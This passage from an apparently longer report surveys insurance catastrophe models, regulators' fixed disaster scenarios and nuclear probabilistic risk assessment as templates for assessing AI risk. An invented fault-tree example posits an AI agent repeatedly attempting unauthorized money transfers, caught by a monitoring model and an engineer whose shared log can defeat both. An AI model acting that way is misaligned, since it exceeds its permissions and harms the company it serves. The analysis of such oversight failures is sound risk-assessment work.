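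An apparent physical limit may only reflect a gap in the record. Cotality's *10 years later the great Tohoku earthquake* reports that before 2011, the Japanese government's model put the largest possible earthquake in Japan at magnitude 8.5. The Tohoku earthquake that March had a magnitude of 9.0 and released five to six times as much energy as an 8.5 would. Moody's *A lookback at the 2011 Great East Japan Tohoku earthquake* notes that 450 years of records for that stretch of seabed contained nothing comparable.

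### Storms and floods that surprised insurers

Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in August 1992, is the insurance industry's best-known failure, but the simulated catalogue performed fairly well. Most insurers then relied on their past claims. Some also tested their portfolios against a small set of severe scenarios. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modelling firm AIR, argue that this practice created blind spots, because other events could do as much damage or more. Karen Clark, AIR's founder, told Business Insurance that before Andrew people put the worst case at about $7 billion. Within hours of landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion, and few believed it. Three weeks later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still gave a figure of $7.8 billion. Insured losses eventually came to $15.5 billion, and at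 least eleven insurers failed.

AIR's estimate was about 16% too low, while the prevailing one was 50% too low. Churney and Ma add that AIR's catalogue already contained Florida hurricanes costing more than $40 billion. Their claim is plausible, although they had a product to sell, because Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of downtown Miami and missed the most expensive property. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) reports that a storm on the same track would now cost insurers $70 billion to $100 billion, and that one hitting Miami directly would cost them more than $200 billion.

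Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was a clearer failure of the models. Modelling firms first put insured losses at $15 billion to $25 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005). Twelve days after landfall, RMS raised its estimate to as much as $60 billion. The catalogues contained plenty of hurricanes, but the models misjudged the damage such a storm would do. ClickClaims' *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025) recounts that modellers had overrated the levees of New Orleans, underrated the commercial property at risk and not fully allowed for storm surge. Even for wind damage alone, the firms' estimates differed widely four days after landfall, when the storm's track was already known. A presentation by the reinsurance broker Holborn (2005) lists EQECAT's range on 2 September as $9 billion to $17 billion and RMS's as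 $20 billion to $35 billion.

An event catalogue can miss a whole type of event, as it did with the Thai floods of 2011. Latchman (2014), also writing for AIR, acknowledges that no commercial model of Thai floods existed at the time. For an insurer that relied on such models, the modelled loss was zero at every probability. The insured loss came to $15 billion and the total economic loss to $46 billion, according to Swiss Re's *A decade on, learning from Thailand’s devastating 2011 floods* (2021). *2011 Thai Floods* (Yokota, Kawakami and Horie, 2013) reports that five Japanese insurers alone paid $4.2 billion, more than twice what the Tohoku earthquake had cost them on commercial policies. The water covered seven industrial parks and more than 800 factories in a country that made 43% of the world's hard disk drives. Insurers also covered companies elsewhere that lost income when their Thai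 suppliers stopped work, often without knowing where those suppliers were.

The flood-modelling firm JBA later built a catalogue for Thailand, and its *Are you prepared for the next Thailand flood?* (2021) estimates that direct damage on this scale should be expected about once in 43 years. At that rate, an insurer doing business in Thailand for ten years has about a one-in-five chance of facing such a flood, so the loss was not extraordinary bad luck. Estimates that include lost business range from once in 60 to once in 200 years, which is well within what a catalogue should contain. Insurers' records contained no large flood losses in Thailand, and an expert quoted by Insurance Journal (2012) concluded that the industry was "fooled by historical experience". Simulating ten thousand more Japanese earthquakes would not have helped, because the catalogue would still have lacked Thai floods.

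A missing peril does not always ruin the estimate. The earthquake models of 2011 also lacked the tsunami, which Cotality puts at about 15% of the insured property damage from Tohoku. Verisk's *Taking a comprehensive view of catastrophe risk worldwide* (2012) places that year's $110 billion of insured losses worldwide at only about a 1-in-15-year level on the firm's global curve. The Thai floods made up roughly a seventh of that total. A reinsurer with policies worldwide could bear the gap, but it helped turn the year's profit into a loss for the five Japanese insurers.

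Modellers have since added flood and tsunami models, but they have also returned to writing scenarios by hand. According to AIR Worldwide's *Unexpected Impacts Across Multiple Lines of Business*, the firm has included "extreme disaster scenarios" with its model releases since the Tohoku earthquake, to cover plausible events that the simulated catalogue may not capture. AIR does not assign probabilities to these scenarios. Many insurers also use their own scenarios, or the fixed ones set by Lloyd's, alongside the exceedance curve.

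### Opponents who adapt

Terrorism models have the same parts as hurricane models but different strengths. Engineers know a good deal about what a bomb of a given size does to the buildings around it, but nobody knows nearly as much about how often someone will set one off at a given address. Clark and colleagues explain that there are tens of thousands of possible targets and hardly any data on each, so the rates come mostly from the judgement of counterterrorism experts. The estimated loss from a particular attack may be quite reliable even though its place on the exceedance curve is close to guesswork. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, even the loss estimates depend much more on judgement.

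Terrorists also choose targets with the defences in mind, and they try to surprise, so a record of past attacks can mislead in a way that a record of past storms doesn't. Lloyd's gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1994 hijackers seized an airliner in Algiers, intending to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, but French commandos stormed it while it was refuelling in Marseille. In 1999 a pilot deliberately crashed an EgyptAir flight from New York into the Atlantic. Before the 2001 attacks, a modeller who worked only from insured losses would have found no case of an airliner flown into a building. Lloyd's recommends searching the past for events that could easily have turned out worse and adding those worse versions to the catalogue. This fills some gaps, but only around events that have happened or nearly happened.

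CyberCube's catastrophe model for cyberattacks combines an event's frequency, footprint (which companies it reaches) and severity. *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, prepared by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter with CyberCube, describes attacks as coming in waves. Criminals find a new technique, defenders learn to block it, and the number of attacks falls until the next technique appears. Guy Carpenter expects AI to shorten the time between peaks, but gives no figure for the net effect on successful attacks.

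If events come in waves, a catalogue with constant rates can badly underestimate the worst years, even when its long-run rates are exactly right. Suppose that an event happens 0.1 times a year on average (another invented figure). If it strikes independently at a steady rate, the chance of two or more in a year is about 0.5%. If it strikes only in one year out of ten, when the rate is 1, the average is the same but that chance is 2.6%, more than five times as high.

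Some insurers have therefore declined to build a catalogue for the most extreme cyberattacks. *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) presents a model that Beazley, Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re spent a year developing together. It has just three scenarios: malicious code hidden in a widely used program, malware that spreads by itself, and an attack on a single industry. When the team applied them to an artificial portfolio of 20,000 policies that resembles the world market, the modelled losses came to more than twice the market's yearly premiums. The team did not think anyone could objectively assign probabilities to the scenarios, and feared that trying would create "an illusion of sophistication".

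The team has a point, since giving every input a probability distribution would have required many more guesses. But placing its scenarios in the tail of cyber risk already involves a rough estimate of their probability. The team bases that placement partly on its knowledge of existing models, and finds it "somewhat reassuring" that its scenarios' losses are similar in size to those in the tails of commercial models. Insurers eventually have to estimate probabilities. Munich Re, for example, sets its risk appetite at the 1-in-1,000-year level and maintains its own models to measure it.

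### Borrowing a loss distribution for AI

AI risk involves adaptive opponents, as terrorism and cyber risk do, but has an even shorter record. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing the missing distributions from processes with longer records. Insurers already do something similar when they use data from one region to model another with the same geology.

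Perrier demonstrates the method on an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Each stage first gets a distribution for how it performs without AI. Picking, for example, takes 10 units of time on average. Next comes the "lookalike", a distribution from a similar process, such as picking by conventional machines. Since AI may also fail in new ways, Perrier adds a small probability ε of a much worse result:

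F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) F_lookalike(t) + ε F_extreme(t)

F(t) is the probability that the result is at most t. AI picking takes 8 units on average in 98% of cases, and in the other 2% the time comes from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. As real data arrive, the analyst re-estimates the parameters and checks whether the borrowed shape still fits.

The stages have to be linked, because a bad forecast can slow down the picking. Perrier links them with a copula and a Markov chain. The copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one and controls how far they move together. The Markov chain moves the business at random between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with fixed probabilities for each move. A computer then simulates the whole process many times, with no AI, with AI in the warehouse only, and with AI in all three stages.

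| | No AI | AI in warehouse only | AI in all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: average total | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Copula: chance of a total above 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Copula: average of the worst 5% | 50 | 45 | 63 |
| Markov chain: average total | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Markov chain: chance of a total above 100 | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Markov chain: average of the worst 5% | 130 | 166 | 211 |

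Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average loss but makes the tail heavier. However, the average falls only in the copula version and rises in the Markov chain version. The two versions also differ on whether AI makes a large loss more likely, and on whether using AI only in the warehouse improves or worsens the worst 5% of cases. Their figures are not directly comparable because they use different scales and thresholds, but even the direction of the effect depends on how the analyst links the stages. In both versions, the tail average rises when AI runs everything.

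That agreement is weak evidence, since the extra tail was an assumption. Perrier chose the 2% for illustration and did not state a value for α, the exponent of the Pareto distribution. Under that distribution, the average of all losses above a level v is αv/(α − 1), which is 1.5 times v if α is 3 and 11 times v if α is 1.1. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything observable about ordinary failures and still differ by a factor of about seven in their estimates of the average tail loss.

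The example also contains mistakes. The "extreme" forecasting errors come from a distribution with an average of 3.74, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 and an average size of about 8, so the supposedly extreme errors are usually smaller than a typical ordinary one. The copula version also seems to add the forecasting error, a percentage that may be negative, to the picking and delivery times, since the average of 13.0 without AI is almost exactly 0 + 10 + 3.1, the sum of the three stages' averages. A large negative error would then cancel out a late delivery. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they show how readily a model can produce a precise-looking tail figure without describing the danger its author had in mind.

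For cases with no data, an appendix suggests asking a language model for samples and fitting the distribution to them. Its example prompt asks for five forecasting errors from a system that is usually accurate but "occasionally produces large outliers". This wording already contains the assumption that the samples are meant to test. Five samples would also include an event with a 2% probability less than one time in ten.

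The borrowing is more convincing for the top rows of the invented table than for the bottom ones. An analyst could base the initial estimates for the AI outage on past cloud outages and those for the malware on past ransomware, and a few years of experience would show whether the fit was poor. Natural pandemics, the obvious comparison for the engineered pandemic, may give a fair idea of the loss but not of how often someone will build a germ with the help of AI. Even decades without such an attack would leave the rate of 0.001 almost untested.

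Even a proxy that matches each part of a system perfectly can fail to capture how the parts fail together. If 100 warehouses each have a 2% chance per year of a breakdown that costs $10 million, the expected loss is $20 million a year, whether or not the breakdowns are independent. If each warehouse has its own machinery and the breakdowns are independent, a year with more than ten is very unlikely. If all 100 run on the same AI model and a single flaw stops them all, there is a 2% chance each year of losing $1 billion. Data from any single warehouse would look the same in both cases. Perrier's method can represent this kind of dependence through the copula, but the simulations use a Gaussian copula, in which failures at different stages become nearly independent as they get more extreme, unless the stages are perfectly correlated. A failure at a shared AI provider would instead tend to cause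 extreme failures at several stages at once.

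## Fixed disaster scenarios in insurance and bank supervision

Supervisors can ask insurers for exceedance curves, yet they still make them estimate their losses from a few disasters written out in advance. One reason is that if every insurer estimates its loss from the same event, the supervisor can add up the estimates to get the whole market's loss. Points on exceedance curves don't add up this way. Suppose one insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million to a Florida hurricane, and another has the same chance of losing $100 million to a Japanese earthquake. Their 1% losses sum to $200 million, but if the two disasters are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is only 0.01%.

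Fixed scenarios also let supervisors examine risks when nobody can credibly estimate how often they occur. *Developing Scenarios for the Insurance Industry* (Strong, Carpenter and Ralph, 2020) recommends scenarios for risks that are poorly understood or can't be quantified. It notes that a scenario's writers and users may disagree about what is plausible. A supervisor who prescribes the scenario ends that disagreement, even if the scenario is a poor choice.

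### The scenarios Lloyd's prescribes

Business at Lloyd's is split among syndicates, groups of investors that each back their own insurance policies. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* describes the mandatory scenarios Lloyd's uses to test each syndicate and the whole market. Every syndicate reports its losses for the compulsory scenarios, which are events that would affect most of the market. A second group of scenarios applies only to syndicates with enough at stake. Each syndicate also writes two of its own, Alternative A and B. A typical hurricane scenario specifies where the storm comes ashore and what it costs the insurance industry, and each syndicate works out its share.

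Under its 2026 reporting guidance, Lloyd's limits a syndicate's loss from any one prescribed scenario. Before reinsurance, the loss can be at most 80% of the sum of the syndicate's required capital and forecast profit. After reinsurance, it can be at most 30%. If that sum is £250 million, the limits are £200 million and £75 million, and a syndicate at both limits is relying on its reinsurers to cover £125 million.

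The limits are the same for a disaster expected once in 50 years and one expected once in 1,000. Lloyd's deals with likelihood through separate returns for its catastrophe model, which produces the exceedance curve.

Lloyd's is still adding scenarios. In January 2026 a Lloyd's Market Association panel on political and credit risk reviewed work on a limited war in the South China Sea, a credit "doom loop" and an optional scenario that underwriters would define (LMA, 2026). The first two don't concern AI, though this panel would have little reason to discuss it. A syndicate that fears a large AI loss could make it one of its two alternative scenarios. But other syndicates would not be estimating their losses from the same event, so Lloyd's could not add up the results to find the market's total loss from an AI failure, which is what insurers most need to know.

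### A car bomb in Atlanta

Under the American Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers and the government share the cost of terrorist attacks. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's losses for the year exceed $200 million.

Since 2017 the Treasury has included an invented attack in its yearly request for data from insurers. The 2024 request used the radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues, who want to extend such exercises to AI, quote the scenario in full. The bomb goes off at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Contamination spreads 200 metres in every direction and about 10 kilometres downwind, across a quarter-circle of some 79 square kilometres. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical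 costs under policies then in force.

The scenario fixed the place, time and weather, so differences between insurers' answers could not come from imagining different attacks. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) puts total losses at about $10.1 billion, of which the government would pay $4.5 billion. Nearly all the federal money would go to captives, which are insurers that companies own to insure themselves. The deductible is based on premiums, and a captive's premiums can be small relative to its losses. A captive that collects $5 million in premiums and has a $500 million loss (invented figures) would pay the first $1 million, and the government would pay 80% of the remaining $499 million. The larger ordinary insurers would get nothing because their losses would all fall within their deductibles.

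The total leaves out small insurers, whom the Treasury does not ask, and liability claims, which it excluded because they are hard to predict. Liability made up 12% of losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the same share here would raise the total to about $11.5 billion. The results also include no probability for the attack. The government's expected cost would be $4.5 million a year if such an attack happened once in 1,000 years and $45,000 a year if it happened once in 100,000 years, and the results give no basis for choosing between these rates.

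The scenario has no probability attached, even though models exist that could supply one. RMS's *Quantifying US Terrorism Risk* describes a catalogue of more than 90,000 simulated attacks on 9,800 targets, and says estimates of the risk are becoming ever more certain. But RMS sells the model, and estimated attack rates rest mostly on judgement. A fixed scenario lets the Treasury find out who would pay for an attack without first settling how likely one is.

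The Treasury changes the scenario every year, so comparing years also shows how much the results depend on the event chosen. The last two rows below come from the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

| Request | Place | Insured loss ($bn) | Government pays ($bn) | Of which to larger ordinary insurers ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
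| 2023 | Las Vegas | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2024 | Atlanta | 10.1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2025 | Newark | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia | 14.6 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

The fourth scenario, Ashburn, was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres. It was the only one in which larger ordinary insurers would need federal money, so an official who had seen only the first three might have concluded that they would not. Cyber losses made up almost nine-tenths of Ashburn's total because so many businesses depended on the cloud services that the data centres ran. Ashburn is also the closest of the four to the shared AI outage that worries insurers, although it starts with an attack.

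The same office also uses simulation where it thinks it can. For the 2026 report, it built artificial portfolios from insurers' cyber policies and ran 10,000 simulations covering three kinds of attack, including ransomware at an email provider. The simulations produced expected annual losses and exceedance curves, but only for the kinds of attack the office had chosen.

### A crisis in weekly instalments

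The British supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), ran a different kind of test in May 2026, a live exercise called the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test. Alfon (2026), in *DyGIST 2026*, explained beforehand that firms would get new information each week and have to respond as if to a real crisis. KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) reports that the three-week exercise included cyber disruption, natural catastrophes and a market downturn. A simulated British windstorm struck on 14 May, according to the bulletins in Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* (2026).

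Because the scenario arrived in instalments, the exercise could test more than whether insurers had enough capital. An insurer with enough money on paper may still take too long to work out what it owes, or discover that two departments were counting on the same cash. A catalogue of separate events can't reveal these problems, nor can a scenario that managers have had months to study. The exercise was still artificial in some ways, since KPMG notes that firms in a real crisis would have had market data and messages from trade bodies to guide them.

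The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its results in November. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that the 25 insurers tested kept the capital they needed, but relied heavily on reinsurance and on support from their parent groups. The PRA had said in its *Update on 2026 DyGIST* that the firms it planned to invite wrote more than 80% of the premiums in the market it supervises, so the exercise covered most of the market for this combination of events. Hughes (2026), in *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*, adds that the PRA found weaknesses in firms' cyber data, so the cyber losses are probably among the less reliable results.

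Outsiders can't check much of this. The Bank of England, of which the PRA is part, said it would publish only aggregate findings, although it had released results for individual life insurers the year before. An aggregate can look healthy while one firm is close to failure, and it doesn't show whether several firms relied on the same reinsurer.

### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The best-documented failure of a fixed scenario comes from American housing finance. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law had created their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and ordered it to test whether they could survive ten years of severe stress. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015)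 reconstructs how the test failed.

By law, OFHEO had to base its scenario on the worst credit losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years, in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the American population. Those losses were on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The test then assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993.

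The test took effect in 2002, and prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company able to meet it was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. At the end of March 2008, they still had substantially more than they needed under the test. On 6 September that year the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

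The scenario was too mild. It assumed house prices would fall 11% from their peak, but they fell 18%. It also assumed prices would rise for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

But a harsher scenario would not have been enough, because the model that turned house prices into defaults was also wrong. When Frame and colleagues ran the model on actual house prices, it still predicted that only about 0.5% of the companies' standard 30-year loans would default within two years. The actual figure was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the old data, borrowers with a deposit of less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those with a deposit of more than 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16.

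Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The test would have shown a capital shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue, if the model had included borrowers' credit scores and a few other variables and the scenario had used the actual fall in house prices.

A third problem was that the test covered only loans already on the books, but the loans that contributed most to the companies' failure dated from 2007 and 2008. Lloyd's avoids this gap by asking for projected losses as well as losses on policies in force. But projections require guessing what business a firm will write, which is why officials had rejected them for OFHEO's test.

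Frame and colleagues don't think the mild scenario proves that the test was badly designed, because one harsh enough to make failure impossible might cost more than it was worth. That is a fair defense of the house-price scenario, but it doesn't excuse going six years without an update while lending changed. AI is changing much faster than mortgages did, so anyone who uses a fixed AI scenario would have to keep revising the loss attached to it, even if the story stayed the same.

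### Preparing for the test

Once a firm knows the scenario, it can improve its result without becoming any safer. Suppose that one prescribed hurricane strikes Miami, and that the syndicate with a limit of £75 million has reached that limit. It can't insure more houses in Miami, but it can insure houses in Tampa, on the other side of Florida, with little effect on the loss it reports. A few years later, it might still pass even though a storm at Tampa would cost it £200 million. (These figures are invented.) The Miami storm may have been typical of the syndicate's large losses when Lloyd's chose it, but no longer be typical because the syndicate planned around it.

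At Lloyd's, the modelled returns should show the build-up of exposure in Tampa, which is a good reason to require them as well as the scenario returns. For a risk with no event catalogue, such as AI, the supervisor has no modelled returns to check.

OFHEO's test created a similar incentive. The law required OFHEO to disclose the model in full, and it published every scenario, equation and parameter. The model did not include credit scores or whether borrowers had documented their income, so a loan with little paperwork needed no more capital than an otherwise identical one with full paperwork. In the data, loans with little paperwork rose from almost none of the companies' new loans before 2002 to about 10% in 2003. This is weak evidence of gaming, because lenders may not have recorded the level of paperwork before 2002 and these loans were becoming more common across the whole market.

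Supervisors can respond by changing the scenario or by keeping it secret until the test begins. The Treasury changes it, and the Federal Register (2026) confirms that every request has contained a new attack. The PRA withheld parts of its scenario by releasing it in weekly instalments. OFHEO could not easily do either, because it had to publish its model and any important change required a cumbersome revision of the published rule.

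Both remedies have drawbacks. The insured loss rose from $1.5 billion for Newark to $14.6 billion for Ashburn, but the attack changed too, so the rise isn't evidence that insurers took on more risk between 2025 and 2026. Secrecy keeps firms from planning around a scenario, as intended, but such planning is one purpose of a reference scenario. A supervisor could keep one scenario fixed to follow trends and add an unannounced one each year, but that would mean more work for firms. Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, report that British insurers already want the live exercise reconsidered, partly because of its heavy reporting demands.

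### Searching for the worst plausible case

Thomas Breuer and colleagues proposed a more systematic method in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009). The analyst sets a limit on how implausible a scenario may be, and a computer searches within that limit for the scenario with the largest loss. This guards against the analyst choosing a scenario that is too mild or that misses the firm's weak spot.

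The method describes a scenario as a list r of risk factors, such as house prices and unemployment. It measures how unusual the combination is by its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

d(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here μ is the vector of the factors' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The search finds the r with the largest loss L(r) among all those with d(r) ≤ h, where h is the chosen limit.

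An invented example shows the advantage over choosing scenarios by hand. Let x be the fall in house prices and y the rise in unemployment, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.5. A bank loses 3x + 4y billion dollars. An analyst who worries about housing might set x = 3 and leave unemployment at its average, for a loss of $9 billion. That scenario's distance from the average is about 3.5, because house prices rarely fall so far without some rise in unemployment. A search for the largest loss within a distance of 3 finds x ≈ 2.5 and y ≈ 2.7, with a loss of about $18 billion, so the analyst's scenario was both less plausible and about half as severe.

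However, the probability of an outcome beyond the limit depends on the number of factors. If the factors follow a normal distribution, about 1% of outcomes lie beyond a distance of 3 with two factors, but about 53% do with ten. The search also relies on the model to find the worst loss, so it would not have corrected OFHEO's outdated estimates of default.

For AI, the main obstacle is estimating Σ. Banks can use decades of figures on house prices and unemployment to estimate how the two move together. The factors behind an AI catastrophe might include how capable models are, how many people try to misuse them, how good the defences are and how many firms depend on one provider. Some of these have no agreed unit, and no record shows how they behave together in a disaster. The missing correlations can greatly change the estimated loss. In the bank example, a correlation of −0.5 would lower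 the worst loss to about $11 billion, and one of 0.9 would raise it to more than $20 billion. With AI, even the sign of a correlation is often unclear, since more capable models could help attackers, defenders or both.

A supervisor could still use part of the idea by setting practical limits, such as an attacker's budget and the number of weeks available, and having specialists look for the greatest damage possible within them. The supervisor would have to set the limits by judgement, and specialists can't search every possibility the way a computer can in the bank example. The loss they found would have no probability attached, like the one in Atlanta.

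## Accident sequences in probabilistic risk assessment

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), nuclear engineers start from the plant, whereas a supervisor who prescribes a disaster starts from a story. They list the events that could begin an accident, trace what happens as each safeguard works or fails, and estimate how often every resulting sequence would occur. Like the supervisor, they finish with a short list of the accidents that matter most, but they choose it after looking at thousands of others.

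### Event trees and fault trees

A PRA begins with initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which splits at every safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the rate of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch on the path, given the events before it.

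Analysts draw a fault tree to find the probability that a safeguard fails. Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962 and Boeing later formalised them, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models use them. A fault tree runs backwards from a failure, called the top event, to the smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. From the tree, analysts work out the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are sufficient to cause the top event but would not be if any one failure were removed.

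Here is a small example with invented figures. Ten times a year, a company's AI agent tries to transfer money without permission. A monitoring model reads the agent's activity log and blocks suspicious transfers. If that fails, an engineer who reads the same log can cut off the agent's access. The monitor misjudges 4% of attempts (M), the engineer misses 1% (E), and the log is down 1% of the time (L), which defeats both safeguards. The monitor therefore fails about 5% of the time and the engineer about 2%. The fault tree for a failure of both is:

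(L or M) and (L or E) = L or (M and E)

The minimal cut sets are {L} and {M, E}. An analyst who overlooked the shared log would multiply 5% by 2% and conclude that both safeguards fail 0.1% of the time. The correct figure is 1% for the log plus 0.04% for the other cut set, or about 1.04%.

| Sequence | Result | Times per year, if failures were independent | Times per year, with the shared log |
|---|---|---|---|
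| Monitor blocks the transfer | No loss | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Monitor fails, engineer cuts off the agent | Small loss | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Both fail | Large loss | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The large loss now occurs once in ten years instead of once in a hundred, although each safeguard is individually as reliable as before. Engineers call the log a common cause. No amount of testing the monitor and the engineer separately would reveal the common cause.

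A real reactor has too many possible accident sequences to follow each one to its end, so analysts group those that would release similar amounts of radioactivity. They can do this because the effect of a release on people downwind doesn't depend on which valve failed.

### From one large pipe break to thousands of sequences

American regulators had previously relied on design-basis accidents, a short list of reference accidents that a reactor must be able to survive. The best known is a sudden, complete break of the largest cooling pipe. The designer has to show, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that emergency cooling would protect the fuel, but doesn't have to estimate how likely the break is.

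This gives engineers a clear target, and regulators still use it. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probabilities. The drawback of the list is that a plant built to survive the largest break may still be vulnerable to a smaller fault followed by several others.

The first full PRA was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Officials had doubts from the start. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one of them, Hanauer: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

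Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. To estimate the harm, the team calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. On the resulting exceedance curve, the yearly probability that a given reactor would kill at least 10 people within a short time was 1 in 3 million. The probability fell to 1 in 10 million for at least 100 deaths and 1 in 100 million for at least 1,000.

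The study also changed the ranking of accident causes, finding that small leaks, human errors and "transients" contributed much of the risk. A transient is any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as the loss of outside power. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if cooling fails. These events look less dramatic than a large pipe break but are much more common.

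### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's figures, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but the numbers much less so. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

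The reviewers found that some of the study's errors overstated the risk, such as ignoring operators' ability to improvise, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Other errors understated it, above all the poor treatment of common-cause failures. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. A fire is hard to represent in a tree of yes-or-no branches because it can be of any size and burn for any length of time.

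But the trees were also useful. Lewis and colleagues noted that the study had identified a check valve problem as the largest contributor to core melts in one common type of reactor, and that the affected plants had since addressed it. An engineer can act on such a finding even if the overall probability is wrong by a factor of ten.

One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than experience already implied. By the study's count, reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor-year, a limit 300 times the study's estimate. Any assurance that the rate was lower than that came from the trees.

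The NRC then withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, it also said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study against the charge of optimism, arguing that its average was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, agreeing with critics that the study understated its uncertainty. In 1989, the NRC published a draft successor covering five plants and commissioned a peer review of it.

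### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Lewis and his colleagues complained that the NRC was not giving small leaks, transients and human error enough weight in its research and regulation. Less than seven months later, in March 1979, all three combined at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cooling water pumps stopped, causing a transient. A relief valve then opened and stuck open, acting as a small leak. Operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

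The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, but it also exposed a weakness in the trees. Listing all the reasons a trained operator might turn down a working system is much harder than estimating how often a pump fails to start.

At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three cores melted. Analysts had long included a total loss of power in their trees. But if they treat generator failures as independent, they multiply several small probabilities and get a very small chance that all the generators fail. One wave disabled almost all of them, just as the missing log defeats both safeguards in the invented example. Most studies also looked at one reactor at a time, which left out the difficulty of dealing with three melting cores at once.

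The record since 1975 suggests that core melts are more common than Rasmussen's team estimated. Five large power reactors have had them: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the observed rate is about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the estimate. Counting Fukushima as a single accident lowers the rate to about one per 6,700.

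This comparison is rough, because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one melt. If the true rate were one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22%, so the American record is compatible with the study. The record is harder to reconcile with the defenders' view that melts are 12 times rarer than the study said, because the chance would then be only about 2%.

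### What a tree can leave out

An event tree is complete in a narrow sense. A safeguard either works or fails, so the branches that follow a given start cover every possibility, and their probabilities add up to 1. The estimated rate of melts can still be too low, because the true rate has two parts:

rate of melts = Σ λᵢ P(melt given i) + λ₀ P(melt given 0)

Here i indexes the listed initiating events, each with a yearly rate λᵢ, and 0 stands for all unlisted ones, like Kaplan and Garrick's extra line. A PRA estimates only the part from the listed events.

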